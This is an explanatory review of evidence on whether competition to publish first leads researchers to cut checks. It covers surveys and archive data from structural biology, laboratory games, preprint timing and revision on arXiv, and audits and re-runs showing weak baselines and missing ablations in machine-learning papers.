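Records of past projects can't show what the same scientist would have done without a rival, so Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment to get closer to an answer. They asked structural biologists to imagine having promising early results, and varied the details at random. Some respondents read that they were fairly confident nobody else was working on a very similar project (less than a 10% chance), while others read that another team very probably was (more than a 90% chance). Each person saw only one version, then estimated how long it would take to finish and submit the paper, and chose from a list of six checks the ones they would do first.

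The 309 people who completed the survey planned to spend 17 months on the project without a likely rival and 11 months with one. With a likely rival, they also planned slightly fewer of six checks: repeating the key experiments, running extra supporting experiments, reviewing the code, reviewing the analysis, proofreading the manuscript and reviewing the literature. If a "yes" counts as one point, a "maybe" as half and a "no" as zero, the average score was 3.4% lower when a rival was likely. One respondent in three changing a single "yes" to a "maybe" would lower the score by about as much. The cuts to repeated and extra experiments were larger, between 5% and 10%.

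The reported cut to the schedule was a third, but the cut to checks was only 3.4%. If these answers are accurate, scientists who fear a rival save most of the time in other ways. But the survey could easily have missed part of the cut to checks. A scientist who would repeat the key experiment five times without a rival, but only once with a rival, would answer "yes" in both cases. People also don't like to admit that they would skip a check, even anonymously.

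In another question, scientists expected more rivals on important projects. Respondents who imagined results good enough for a top journal put the chance of a competing team at 72%, compared with 57% for results that would suit a middling journal. Both figures are far above the share of structures that ended up in a recorded race. The archive only records races between teams at a late stage of work on near-identical proteins, so it undercounts rivals, but many of these scientists probably also expect competitors they don't have.

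To see whether structural biology is unusual, Hill and Stein also sent the survey to researchers in cell biology, ecology, horticulture, immunology, biochemistry, inorganic chemistry, condensed-matter physics, optics and social psychology. They received 8,237 complete answers, including those from structural biologists. A likely rival made respondents in every field plan to finish sooner. It also lowered the score for checks in ten of the eleven groups, two of which were samples of structural biologists, and the drop was statistically significant in nine. Structural biology differed only in that its scientists expected many more rivals on important projects, while importance made less difference in other fields. The reaction to a rival therefore seems general, but the tendency for the most important work to suffer most may be weaker elsewhere.

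None of these fields is computer science. Condensed-matter physics is perhaps the closest to machine learning, because its researchers also post papers on arXiv, but its experiments and customs are quite different.

About one in ten of the structural biologists answered the survey, as did about one in twelve of the nearly 100,000 people contacted in the wider round. Because the survey versions were assigned at random, the difference between them is a fair measure for the people who replied. But scientists who have had a bad experience with a rival may be more willing to answer a survey about rivals, and they may react more strongly than others. The survey also recorded what scientists planned to do, not what they did.

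### A game with real choices

Laboratory games record what people do with money at stake, though the task is only a simplified version of research. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) had players choose between publishing early and collecting more data. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected any data, so they couldn't search the results afterwards for a comparison that happened to work.

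Players gathered pieces of information one at a time and then guessed which of two possible states of the world was true. More information made a correct guess more likely, but it took time to gather. Suppose, for example, that 60% of the balls in an urn are blue and the rest are yellow, and a player has to guess which colour is in the majority. A player who guesses the colour drawn most often will be right 60% of the time after one draw, about 73% after nine and about 85% after 25. Each extra draw helps a little less than the one before.

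In one version of the game, players earned a reward for every correct guess. In the other, a competitor could guess first and take the reward. Players who faced a competitor guessed with less information and were wrong more often. Because players were randomly assigned to a version, the competition caused the difference.

Tiokhin and Derex also tested a possible benefit of competition, that it makes people work harder. In some rounds, players had to solve arithmetic problems to get each piece of information, so they could keep up with a rival by solving them faster. The results didn't settle whether competition made players solve the problems faster.

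*Rivals in the dark* describes an earlier, similar game in which players sampled two uncertain options before choosing one, and a rival could take the better option while they were still sampling. Competition drastically reduced how much people sampled. The paper's simulations suggest that this can be sensible, because a player who expects a fast rival, or who doesn't know how long the rival will sample, does best by sampling very little. Such uncertainty may be why scientists rush when they have no particular competitor in mind.

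These games leave out most of what might keep a scientist careful. The players have no reputation to lose, and nobody reviews their guesses or tries to repeat them years later. A hurried player can save time only by gathering less information, whereas a hurried researcher has other ways. The games are good evidence that people settle for less information when a faster rival can take the reward. They don't show how large the effect is in a laboratory, where a careless paper can damage a career.

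### What losing a race costs, and what scientists expect

In a 1974 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, nearly two-thirds of the scientists had been scooped at least once, and a third were moderately or very worried that their current work would be scooped, according to Hill and Stein. Whether that worry is reasonable depends on how much a scooped team loses.

In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured the loss by comparing the winners and losers of 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. The losing team had always finished its structure before the winner's became public, so it would have been first without the winner. A broken machine or a slow reviewer can delay a team by several weeks, so chance decides many of these races, but not all of them. Teams from top-50 universities made up 28% of the winners and 22% of the losers, but allowing for such differences hardly changed the results.

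Losing a priority race reduced the rewards for a discovery, but not drastically. About 88% of winning structures led to a published paper, and the rate for losing structures was 2.6 percentage points lower. Winners had a 32% chance of getting into a top-ten journal, compared with about 26% for losers. The losing paper received about 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

Most of the citation penalty for losing a race comes from editors' decisions rather than readers'. Among races where both papers appeared in ranked journals, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Of the scooped papers published in leading journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90% were already under review when the rival's structure became public. A team that loses just before submitting seems to have very little chance of publishing in those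 journals.

Scientists expect being scooped to be much worse than the archive data show. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and to estimate how likely they were to be scooped and how much it would hurt them. The table compares their average answers with what happened in the archive, both overall and in the cases closest to the imagined one. In those cases, one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, and the losing team was scooped soon after uploading its structure.

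| | Scientists' estimate | All cases | Closest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing a scooped paper | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Even compared with the closest cases, scientists overestimated the chance of being scooped more than threefold and the loss of citations more than fourfold. Some of the gap may come from how they understood the question. They might also feel scooped by a paper on a related protein, but the archive data only include races involving near-identical proteins. Only 822 of the 8,984 scientists sent the survey responded, and the most anxious may have been the most likely to reply.

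Some researchers' fear of being scooped is closer to the truth than the averages suggest. Over the five years after a race, scooped authors received 20% fewer citations to their other work than the winners did. Among those who had published their first paper no more than seven years earlier, the gap was 34%, and they were also 12% less likely to publish another biomedical paper. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of their combined citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Coming second therefore does more harm to a doctoral student in a little-known group, who also has less to gain from coming first.

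The delay between the two papers matters even more. Structures that became public within a month of the winner's lost no citations, while those that came eight months later lost about half. This partly reflects the teams' choices, since a team that has lost may decide to take its time. Teams that learned they had lost before they finished their own structure took about 1.4 years longer than teams that learned after uploading, included more structures in their papers, and wrote more about what the protein does. A lost race can lead to a more thorough paper, presumably because the losing team needs something new to say.

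One large difference between structural biologists and machine-learning researchers is when they risk being scooped. About 80% of the structural biologists in the survey said they rarely or never share a paper before a journal publishes it, so a rival could appear at any time during the months they spend waiting for reviewers. A machine-learning team that posts a preprint has little to fear once the paper is written. Its risk comes earlier, in the weeks when it has a good headline result but hasn't yet run the baselines, ablations and extra seeds.

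## What computing researchers say, and what preprint records show

Researchers studying whether racing affects machine learning have had to ask authors about it or look at the dates and versions of their preprints, because the field has no archive with quality scores for papers like those the Protein Data Bank has for structures.

### Why authors post before review

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 people for about an hour each on how and why they post preprints. Eight worked on AI, four on human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and three on both. Eight were students, five were professors, one was a postdoc and one was a software engineer. Five posted all their papers as preprints, and two had never posted a preprint.

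Several of the researchers post preprints because they are afraid of being scooped. One doctoral student said that a conference can take a year or more to accept a paper, and that somebody else may publish the idea in the meantime. Another described posting as putting a time stamp on an idea. A third remembered two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart, and thought that either team would have been scooped if it had held its paper back. He thought people keep having the same ideas because everything now comes down to deep learning.

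But these remarks are about papers that the authors had already written, and posting a finished manuscript a year earlier doesn't remove any baselines from it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some authors post sooner because they believe a rival is close, but they provide little evidence about whether those authors also test less.

The student who worried about slow conferences came closest to describing a change in how research is done. He said that researchers used to be able to spend a year on a good problem and make the result solid, but now have to look for "low-hanging fruit" and either give a problem up or do it fast. He was mostly talking about which problems people choose, and a small problem may need fewer experiments, so a quick paper on it can still be careful. He also blamed the pace on social media and the fear of missing out, which can hurry a researcher who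 has no particular rival.

Participants also had many motives besides fear of rivals. Thirteen wanted their work to be more visible, nine described posting as a norm in their community, and eleven complained about the quality or strictness of peer review. One compared arXiv to insurance, because a paper that comes out a year late loses the citations that went to somebody else in the meantime. Many of them would presumably post early even if they knew nobody else was working on the same thing.

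Ten participants worried about the lack of quality control on preprint servers. The student who talked about low-hanging fruit saw a lot of overclaiming and incomplete work. A professor with more than thirty years of experience instead attributed the bad papers to people using arXiv as a home for work that conferences keep rejecting. Such papers are old and were not rushed out to beat a competitor. The participants were also describing other people's papers. None of the participants Zhou and colleagues quote mentions leaving a baseline or an ablation out of their own work, but the interviewers asked about preprints, not experiments, so it might not have come up.

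Fifteen interviews can show that a motive exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample, ten out of 15 would fit a true share anywhere from about 38% to 88%. Zhou and colleagues didn't sample at random but recruited by email and through ads on X, and only eleven of the 15 participants worked on AI. Participants who didn't mention scooping may also not have thought of it during the interview.

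*That's important, but* (2023) reports interviews in which computer scientists explained how they think about the unintended harm their research might do. Several said they had too little time for this and usually moved fast, though they wished they could slow down. A full professor said that junior researchers don't get "enough oxygen" to think about such things. These researchers skipped work they believed in, but the pressure they described was to produce more papers, and it would exist even without a race for any one result.

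### Half-finished papers and planted flags

The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho linked priority races to incomplete papers in a blog post about a poll he ran in early 2016. He wrote that a flood of papers appears on arXiv a day or two after each conference deadline, and that many are "half-baked". He suggested that researchers don't want to lose credit to a competitor who uploads first, and that they may naively assume they can always post a better version later. Cho admitted that he had done this himself. He thought it wasted readers' time, since they spend up to half an hour on a paper before deciding to wait for the next version. He also warned that papers without thorough experiments can lead readers to the wrong conclusion.

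About two-thirds of respondents to Cho's poll said they posted their conference submissions on arXiv. Cho warned readers not to rely much on the poll, because most respondents were people close to him.

A team that posts a paper the day after a submission deadline wrote it for that deadline. Fear of a rival can explain why the team posted it before getting reviews, but the paper was already underdeveloped when the team submitted it, and the deadline alone could explain that.

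The best-known complaint came in 2017 from Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language). He criticized *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, a paper from a prestigious Montreal laboratory. According to Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017), Goldberg accused the paper's authors of overselling and "flag-planting", which means claiming a topic with an early paper that does very little on it. They had tested their method partly on sentences from simple artificial grammars, and Goldberg pointed out that some of these sentences were ungrammatical. He objected because everyone who later worked on the topic would have to cite the paper, however poor it was.

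If Goldberg was right about the citations, teams have a stronger incentive to rush than in Hill and Stein's model, where credit rises with quality and a team that posts a thin paper loses some of it. If a broad title and an early date earn nearly all the credit, a team gains almost nothing by waiting, and even a 1% monthly risk that a rival will post first is reason enough to post today.

Goldberg's critics defended arXiv more than they defended the paper. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, said that posting on arXiv was much more efficient than traditional publishing, and that research communities need time to adopt each other's methods. François Chollet, a researcher at Google, agreed that people post half-baked papers to be first, and blamed poor incentives.

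In *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*, Ehud Reiter (2017), who studies computer-generated text, said that he had seen similar problems in papers that had passed peer review at top conferences. He described a 2016 paper in which the system was evaluated only with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words a computer's text shares with a human reference text. Reiter considers BLEU a questionable way to judge this kind of system. One of the main training sets was text produced by an older, hand-written program, and the presenter didn't know about earlier work on the problem. Another three months would probably not have helped the team, because they didn't know what a good evaluation in that field looked like. Thin evaluations can therefore have causes other than haste.

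None of the people in this argument had data on it. There also seems to be no survey asking machine-learning authors how often rivals have scooped them, how likely they think it is, or what they would cut to avoid it. Hill and Stein's questionnaire would work for this with few changes, but they didn't send it to computer scientists.

The closest recent survey, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), is of mathematicians. It includes several accounts of being scooped with the help of AI. In one, a laboratory showed unfinished work to a visiting student, who then privately sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent lost what they called a moderate result to a group that used AI. Others had become afraid to share ongoing work, and one had become reluctant to publicise even preprints on social media.

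These mathematicians mostly reacted by becoming more secretive, not by hurrying. Secrecy could still make racing worse. If everyone hides unfinished work, nobody can tell whether they have a rival, and players facing that kind of uncertainty in *Rivals in the dark* gathered very little information. It is unclear how far this applies to machine learning, since a mathematician with a correct proof has no baselines left to run.

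### When preprints appear

Preprint dates are a better guide than recollections to what authors do. Wang et al. (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, found arXiv versions of 1,158 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Their authors had posted 948 (82%) before the conference announced its decisions. The share was 72% for 2019 and 91% for 2020, but the rise may not be real, because Wang et al. stopped counting in February 2020, soon after that year's decisions, and so missed any 2020 papers posted later.

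According to the dates in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, roughly a quarter of ICML 2023 submissions were posted as preprints between the deadline and the release of the reviews. This fits Cho's description of a flood just after the deadline. Security researchers seem to do the same, though fewer of them post preprints at all. In *TopVenues* (2026), 29.2% of 2,537 papers from the four leading security conferences had a matching preprint, and the median preprint appeared 154 days before the conference. Those conferences usually close submissions more than 154 days ahead, so the typical preprint appeared after submission.

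Posting a preprint after submitting a paper doesn't shorten its experiments. If fear that a rival will publish first cuts evaluation short, the effect should be easiest to find in papers posted before any deadline forced the authors to finish.

There is some evidence that these early papers do worse, but it is hard to interpret. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) matched 14,012 submissions to arXiv preprints and found that papers posted at or after submission had an acceptance rate about 6.4 percentage points higher than papers posted earlier. The earlier papers may have been less finished, but some may also have already been rejected by another conference, and a paper that has been rejected once is more likely to be rejected again.

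In the same study, reviewers accepted 44% of the papers submitted at least a week before the deadline and about 43% of those submitted at the last minute, which counts against blaming last-minute haste. Upload time is only a rough measure of haste, though, since authors can usually upload a draft early and keep replacing it until the deadline.

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* measures quality differently, by how authors who submitted several papers to ICML 2023 ranked their own work. On average, their high-ranked and low-ranked papers went up on arXiv at about the same time, but more of the low-ranked papers appeared either very early or very late. The late ones were often papers that ICML had rejected. The very early ones could be hasty preprints or old papers being submitted to their second or third conference.

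Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked a narrower question in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, namely whether posting early helps a paper get accepted. They used 10,297 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022, of which authors had posted 1,486 before the reviewing deadline. Their method goes like this:

1. They paired each early-posted paper with a similar one that wasn't posted early, matching on 18 features such as topic, length and how often other researchers had cited the authors.
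2. They compared acceptance rates between the two groups. This difference mixes the effect of posting with any difference in quality that the 18 features miss.
3. To remove the quality part, they compared how many papers in each group later became highly cited, on the theory that better papers get both more acceptances and more citations.
4. They subtracted the citation difference from the acceptance difference.

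As a hypothetical example, if early-posted papers were 10 points more likely to be accepted and 7 points more likely to become highly cited, the estimated effect of posting would be the difference, 3 points. Elazar and colleagues estimated this effect in nine ways, varying the cut-off for "highly cited" and the number of years. The effect was below 4 points in seven of the nine, and in four it was not statistically significant. They found no evidence that the effect differed between famous and obscure authors.

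The method assumes that posting early doesn't itself bring a paper more citations, but Goldberg said it does. If he was right, part of the 7 points in the example comes from posting, and the subtraction removes too much. Elazar and colleagues discussed this objection. They counted each paper's citations from the day it first became public, so early papers got no head start. They said they knew of no work showing that flag-planting happens, and doubted it was common enough to spoil their results. They seem right that nobody had measured it, but that doesn't show it is rare.

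So authors who post early gain little in the review process itself. The credit and attention they hope for must come from elsewhere, and the attention is often modest. In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 about whether they had seen particular preprints before reviewing. Reviewers said they had about 11% of the time for papers from the ten highest-ranked institutions and about 7% of the time for the rest. A date stamp proves who was first even if few people read the paper, but a little-known team still depends on later authors noticing the work.

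### Whether authors finish the paper later

A dated preprint secures priority at once, so racing would do little harm if teams then finished their experiments and uploaded a better version. Readers would have to rely on an incomplete paper for only a few months.

arXiv makes this easy. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, explained the system in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017). In arXiv's early days authors could replace a paper under the same identifier, which meant that new content could seem to carry the old date. arXiv now keeps every version with its own date and shows readers the newest one by default. A team that adds an ablation in March keeps its January date for the idea.

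Most authors don't post a revised version of their preprint. Three sources count how many papers have more than one version: *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) for all fields, *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) for computer science, and *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) for recent work on natural language processing.

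| Papers on arXiv | Share with more than one version | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, about 1.2 million papers | 35% | *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* |
| Computer science, later published | 39.5% | *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* |
| Computer science, not published | 27.0% | *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* |
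| Natural language processing, 2026 | 41% | *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* |

Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 77% of computer-science preprints eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue. Combined with the table, this means that authors never revise about 63% of them.

An unrevised preprint may still be thorough. Its authors may have finished everything before posting, or put the improved version only in the conference proceedings. One of Zhou's participants said that authors sometimes have to make changes for reviewers that they don't believe in, and that the original on arXiv is the version they like most. A revision, meanwhile, may only correct typos. Many researchers with published papers upload a new version only because a conference has accepted the paper, so the 39.5% includes many who weren't returning to unfinished work on their own initiative.

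In the 2026 papers on natural language processing, the average main text grew by about one page, from 7,349 words in the first version to 8,148 in the latest. The field's main conferences allow an extra page in the final version of an accepted paper, which may fully explain the growth. The researchers were studying how often authors use the phrase "rather than", so they had no reason to check whether the added text contained experiments.

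Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, compared the first drafts and final versions of 2,054 submissions to EMNLP 2025, a large conference on natural language processing, to see which parts changed. On a scale where 0 means identical and higher numbers mean more rewriting, the median was 0.31 for sections such as methods and results, and 0.13 for introductions, conclusions and discussions of earlier work. Papers that reviewers had initially given middling to low scores changed length the most. These results are consistent with authors adding experiments that reviewers had asked for, but also with authors rewriting confusing methods sections.

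The most direct evidence on experiments comes from *ARIES* (2023), a collection of AI papers with their reviews and revisions. Annotators sorted 182 review comments by what the reviewer wanted, and checked whether the authors had done it:

| What the reviewer wanted | Share of requests that authors met |
|---|---|
| Discuss a related paper | 67% |
| Remove something, such as a misleading claim | 50% |
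| Define a term or symbol | 47% |
| Explain a detail | 39% |
| Report another metric or analysis of an existing experiment | 39% |
| Try the method on another task or dataset | 33% |
| Use an earlier method to improve the new one | 33% |
| Compare with another baseline | 32% |

Authors complied least often with requests that required new experiments. Only about 25 comments asked for a baseline, so the 32% rate is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 54%. Some of the requests may also have been unreasonable, and authors can answer a reviewer in the discussion without changing the paper. But these authors had a strong reason to comply, because the reviewers could still influence whether the conference accepted the paper. Authors whose preprint is not under review don't have that reason.

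Authors do revise when a review process prompts them. In *CASIMIR* (2024), a collection of papers mostly from AI conferences, the revised papers averaged about 3.5 versions each. Reviewers may therefore do more than time alone to get a preprint finished.

No study seems to have counted the baselines, ablations and seeds that authors add between the first and last arXiv versions of a paper, even though every version is public. A researcher could collect pairs of near-identical preprints that appeared within days of each other, like the two that Zhou's participant remembered, and compare their first versions with those of similar papers that had no rival. If racing makes evaluation less thorough, the raced papers should contain fewer checks at first. If authors finish the work later, the gap should close in later versions. arXiv may also be the only good record, because a revised paper may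 overwrite the first draft at recent ICLR and NeurIPS conferences, according to Lu.

The limited evidence suggests that most teams don't go back and finish their evaluations. It comes from counts of preprint versions and from papers under review, and nobody has checked whether teams in a race behave differently from other teams.

### More papers, and a limit on them

The number of preprints affects both how many rivals a team has and how likely anyone is to notice a thin paper. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice the 20,569 it received two years earlier. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who criticises arXiv's new limit, writes that submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period.

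arXiv's moderators have struggled to keep up. The September papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, as Boboris reported when announcing the limit. According to Gault (2026), who covered the change for 404 Media, arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", of authors who cut one study into several papers, and of dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers, which can delay everybody else's by days or weeks. Such a delay is costly for a team in a priority race, because a rival's paper may become public first.

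Pressure to publish more can explain thin papers of this kind even without a race. Someone who splits a study into four papers wants a longer list of publications, and someone who has an AI write ten papers a month probably isn't worried about a particular competitor. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, that pressure alone was enough to spread poor methods.

arXiv's limit of two papers a month is a response to that pressure. Rejected submissions count towards it, and a person may have only three active submissions at a time. Boboris called it a stopgap while arXiv works out better tools and rules. arXiv had earlier stopped accepting most computer science review articles and position papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and threatened one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written papers. Avasthi objects that the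 limit ties the amount of science on record to how much time volunteers have, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days.

The limit applies to new papers, not revisions, which settles the doubt that telescoper raised. Authors can replace a paper freely up to its fifth version, and once a week after that. The rule gives prolific authors a small, useful incentive to add missing ablations to an old preprint, which doesn't count toward the limit, instead of submitting a separate follow-up paper, which uses one of the month's two places. Most researchers never write two papers a month, so the rule won't affect them.

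Total submissions didn't fall in the limit's first month. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions per day rose only about 1% from September. Doubling in two years works out at about 3% a month, so growth may have slowed. A single month is too short to tell, especially as ICLR's deadline fell on 25 September and many authors would have posted their papers around the end of that month.

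## Audits and re-runs of published machine-learning methods

The number of versions of a preprint shows how often its authors revised it, but not how good the original experiments were. To judge the experiments, some researchers audit papers by reading a large batch and recording which checks each one contains. Others run the experiments again. AI programs now do much of this work, so researchers published several very large studies of both kinds in 2026. These studies give a good picture of how limited evaluations are, but almost none recorded whether a paper's authors had a rival.

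### What papers report

The clearest improvement is in graph machine learning, which deals with linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or papers that cite one another. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to collect 27,723 published scores on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Standard deviations, which show how much a score varies across repeated training runs, appeared in 36.4% of the papers from 2017. The share reached about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

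Machine learning became far more crowded over those years, so if crowding alone made authors careless, reporting standard deviations should have become rarer. It became more common, but that doesn't show that evaluations became thorough. Ritzert counted a paper if more than 30% of its scores came with a standard deviation, and a team can report one for every score while comparing its method with a badly tuned baseline. Major conferences also began to use reproducibility checklists, which may have led authors to report more whether or not they had rivals.

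Two smaller fields show no such improvement. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs, drawn at random from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023. Two of the researchers checked each paper for nine problems. They found 427 in total, typically four per paper, and only one paper had none. Some problems are minor, such as the 50 papers being behind a paywall. Others are more serious. In 31 papers, the method either wasn't tested on data it hadn't seen or it was unclear whether it had been, and 82 papers had no link to the code. The number of problems per paper didn't fall over the five years.

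The other field is evolutionary computation, in which a program improves candidate solutions by repeatedly changing and combining them. In *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues (2026) checked 168 papers published between 2016 and 2025 in one track of the field's main conference. The average paper supplied 62% of the items on their checklist, and the differences between years could easily be due to chance. They gave credit for an item if a paper contained any valid evidence of it, but only three papers came with enough material to attempt a full reproduction without contacting the authors.

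The Chinese news report *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) described a program built on the language model GPT-5 that searched published AI papers for objective errors. The program found an average of 3.8 errors per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. More than half of the errors in the whole collection were in mathematics and formulas, so the rise may have little to do with baselines or ablations. If papers also got longer, they would contain more errors even if authors were just as careful.

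Self-improving AI is a newer and faster-moving topic. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies of systems that their authors describe as recursively self-improving, meaning that the system gets better at making further improvements to itself. Such a system repeatedly changes itself and keeps the changes that seem to help, so its final score could be the result of one lucky sequence. To find out, researchers have to run the whole process again. Only 22% of the studies did this at least twice and tested the results. In 60% of the studies, the authors tested the finished system on tasks they hadn't used to choose between versions.

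The most ambitious claim in these studies is that the improvement process itself became better. To test this, a team can run the old and new processes from the same starting system, with the same computing budget, and compare the results. Of the 26 studies that made the claim, 23 included some related comparison, but only four included this one. The other comparisons lack a matched baseline, so a reader can't tell whether the process improved or simply had a better system to work on or more computing power.

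Reviewers often ask about ablations. For *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected about 89,100 reviews of roughly 22,800 papers submitted to ICLR from 2023 to 2025. Nearly half of the papers had at least one review that mentioned ablations, though some of those reviewers were presumably praising them. A language model found requests for a new ablation in the reviews of 5,960 papers, about 26% of the total. In a sample of 50 of these papers, the authors agreed with the request and supplied the ablation 41 times, either in their reply to the reviewers or in a later version.

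Authors met requests for ablations much more often in Abramovich and Chechik's study than they met requests for another baseline in *ARIES*, where the rate was only about a third. Part of the difference is that Abramovich and Chechik counted results that appeared only in a reply. An ablation is also easier to add, because the team already has its own method running. Review therefore leads authors to add many missing ablations, at least in papers that go through it. Teams could probably have run some of these ablations before submission, since they managed to run them during a short discussion period. They may have run out of time before the deadline, or they may have waited to see which ablations reviewers would want.

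Nobody seems to have counted how many machine-learning papers include a failure analysis. The closest evidence is about abstracts. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sampled papers that apply machine learning to partial differential equations, which describe things like fluid flow. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both good and bad ones, and none mentioned only bad ones. Papers may discuss failures later in the text, but many readers read only the abstract.

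How easily others can fill gaps in a paper's evaluation depends on what its authors released. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code. Authors had released code for 87 of the papers, but the agent found the code behind every result it traced in only eight of those. It also reported 609 places where paper and code disagreed or something was missing. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of these reports and judged 10% wrong or trivial. *ReproBridge* (2026) includes a typical disagreement, in which a paper gives a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times smaller than the one in its released code, so a team that follows the paper will train a different model from the one the authors tested.

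### What happened when somebody re-ran the comparison

Re-runs have cast doubt on reported gains in machine learning many times. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, by Lipton and Steinhardt, describes work by Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published gains in language modeling came from better tuning rather than from the complicated new architectures credited with them. With equal tuning, the best model was a plain LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997. Others found similar problems in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and in generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. Similarly, in 2009, Armstrong and colleagues found that search engine researchers had kept comparing their methods with the same weak baselines, and that years of reported improvements added up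 to no meaningful gain.

Since then, authors in at least some fields have become better at repeating runs, but weak baselines remain common. Different papers often test the same baseline on the same data, so Ritzert could compare the scores he collected across papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one score was significantly worse than a score another paper had already published for the same method.

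Suppose a paper lists a baseline at 70 points when somebody had already published a score of 76 for the same baseline, and the best score of any method is 80. The baseline appears to be 10 points behind the best method when it is really 4 behind, so the better score closes 60% of the gap. In Ritzert's collection, the better published score closed at least half of the gap for 38.5% of the understated scores.

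The 67.1% figure makes the problem look more common than it is, because a paper with dozens of scores needs only one weak one to count. Of the individual scores, 16.8% were significantly lower than one already published. Even this share is probably a little high, because Ritzert compared each score with every earlier one without correcting for multiple comparisons, and some of the "better" scores will just be lucky runs. Two papers can also use the same name for slightly different methods. Still, one weak score in six is a lot, because baselines are meant to show how much a new method adds.

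Understated baselines were less common on a set of benchmarks with a maintained public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up the best score so far. This suggests that some authors report weak scores because they don't know about better ones. Sometimes the weak score comes from the benchmark's creators. The paper that introduced one benchmark for long-range connections in graphs understated the performance of a simple, well-known network, which tied or beat everything else on one of the benchmark's datasets once other researchers tuned it properly. Until then, newer Transformer-based designs seemed to have a bigger advantage than they did. A team could have copied the published baseline in good faith, even without any time pressure.

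McGreivy and Hakim re-ran comparisons from papers that use neural networks to solve equations for fluid flow faster than the standard programs engineers use. Those programs divide space into a grid, and can trade accuracy for speed because a coarser grid gives a rougher answer much sooner.

McGreivy and Hakim required a fair comparison between a neural network and a standard program for solving the same equation to match the two on accuracy or on running time. Suppose the standard program takes 100 seconds on a fine grid, while the neural network takes one second but is off by 3%. A paper could then report that the network is 100 times faster. On a coarse grid, however, the standard program takes half a second and is also off by 3%, so at equal accuracy the network is half as fast. McGreivy and Hakim also required the standard program to be an efficient one for the equation, since some are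 hundreds of times slower than others.

They found 82 papers that compared a neural network with a standard program, and the authors of 76 claimed to have won. In 60 of these 76 papers (79%), the baseline was weak by one or both rules. Another two were doubtful, and 14 were fair. The fair papers tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, mostly from highly cited papers. The neural network lost seven of the ten. Five of them show how far the results moved:

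| Problem | Citations | Neural network's speed as published | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow of an incompressible fluid | 941 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Movement of a substance carried by a flow | 911 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Flow of an incompressible fluid | 429 | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of a fluid | 230 | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
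| Poisson's equation, used to find pressure in a fluid | 2 | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The researchers chose which papers to re-run, so seven out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also judged the baselines themselves, though they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The review stops in April 2023 and leaves out whole areas, including weather forecasting. Within these limits, it is still unusually strong evidence, because the re-runs show that replacing the weak baselines changes which method performs best.

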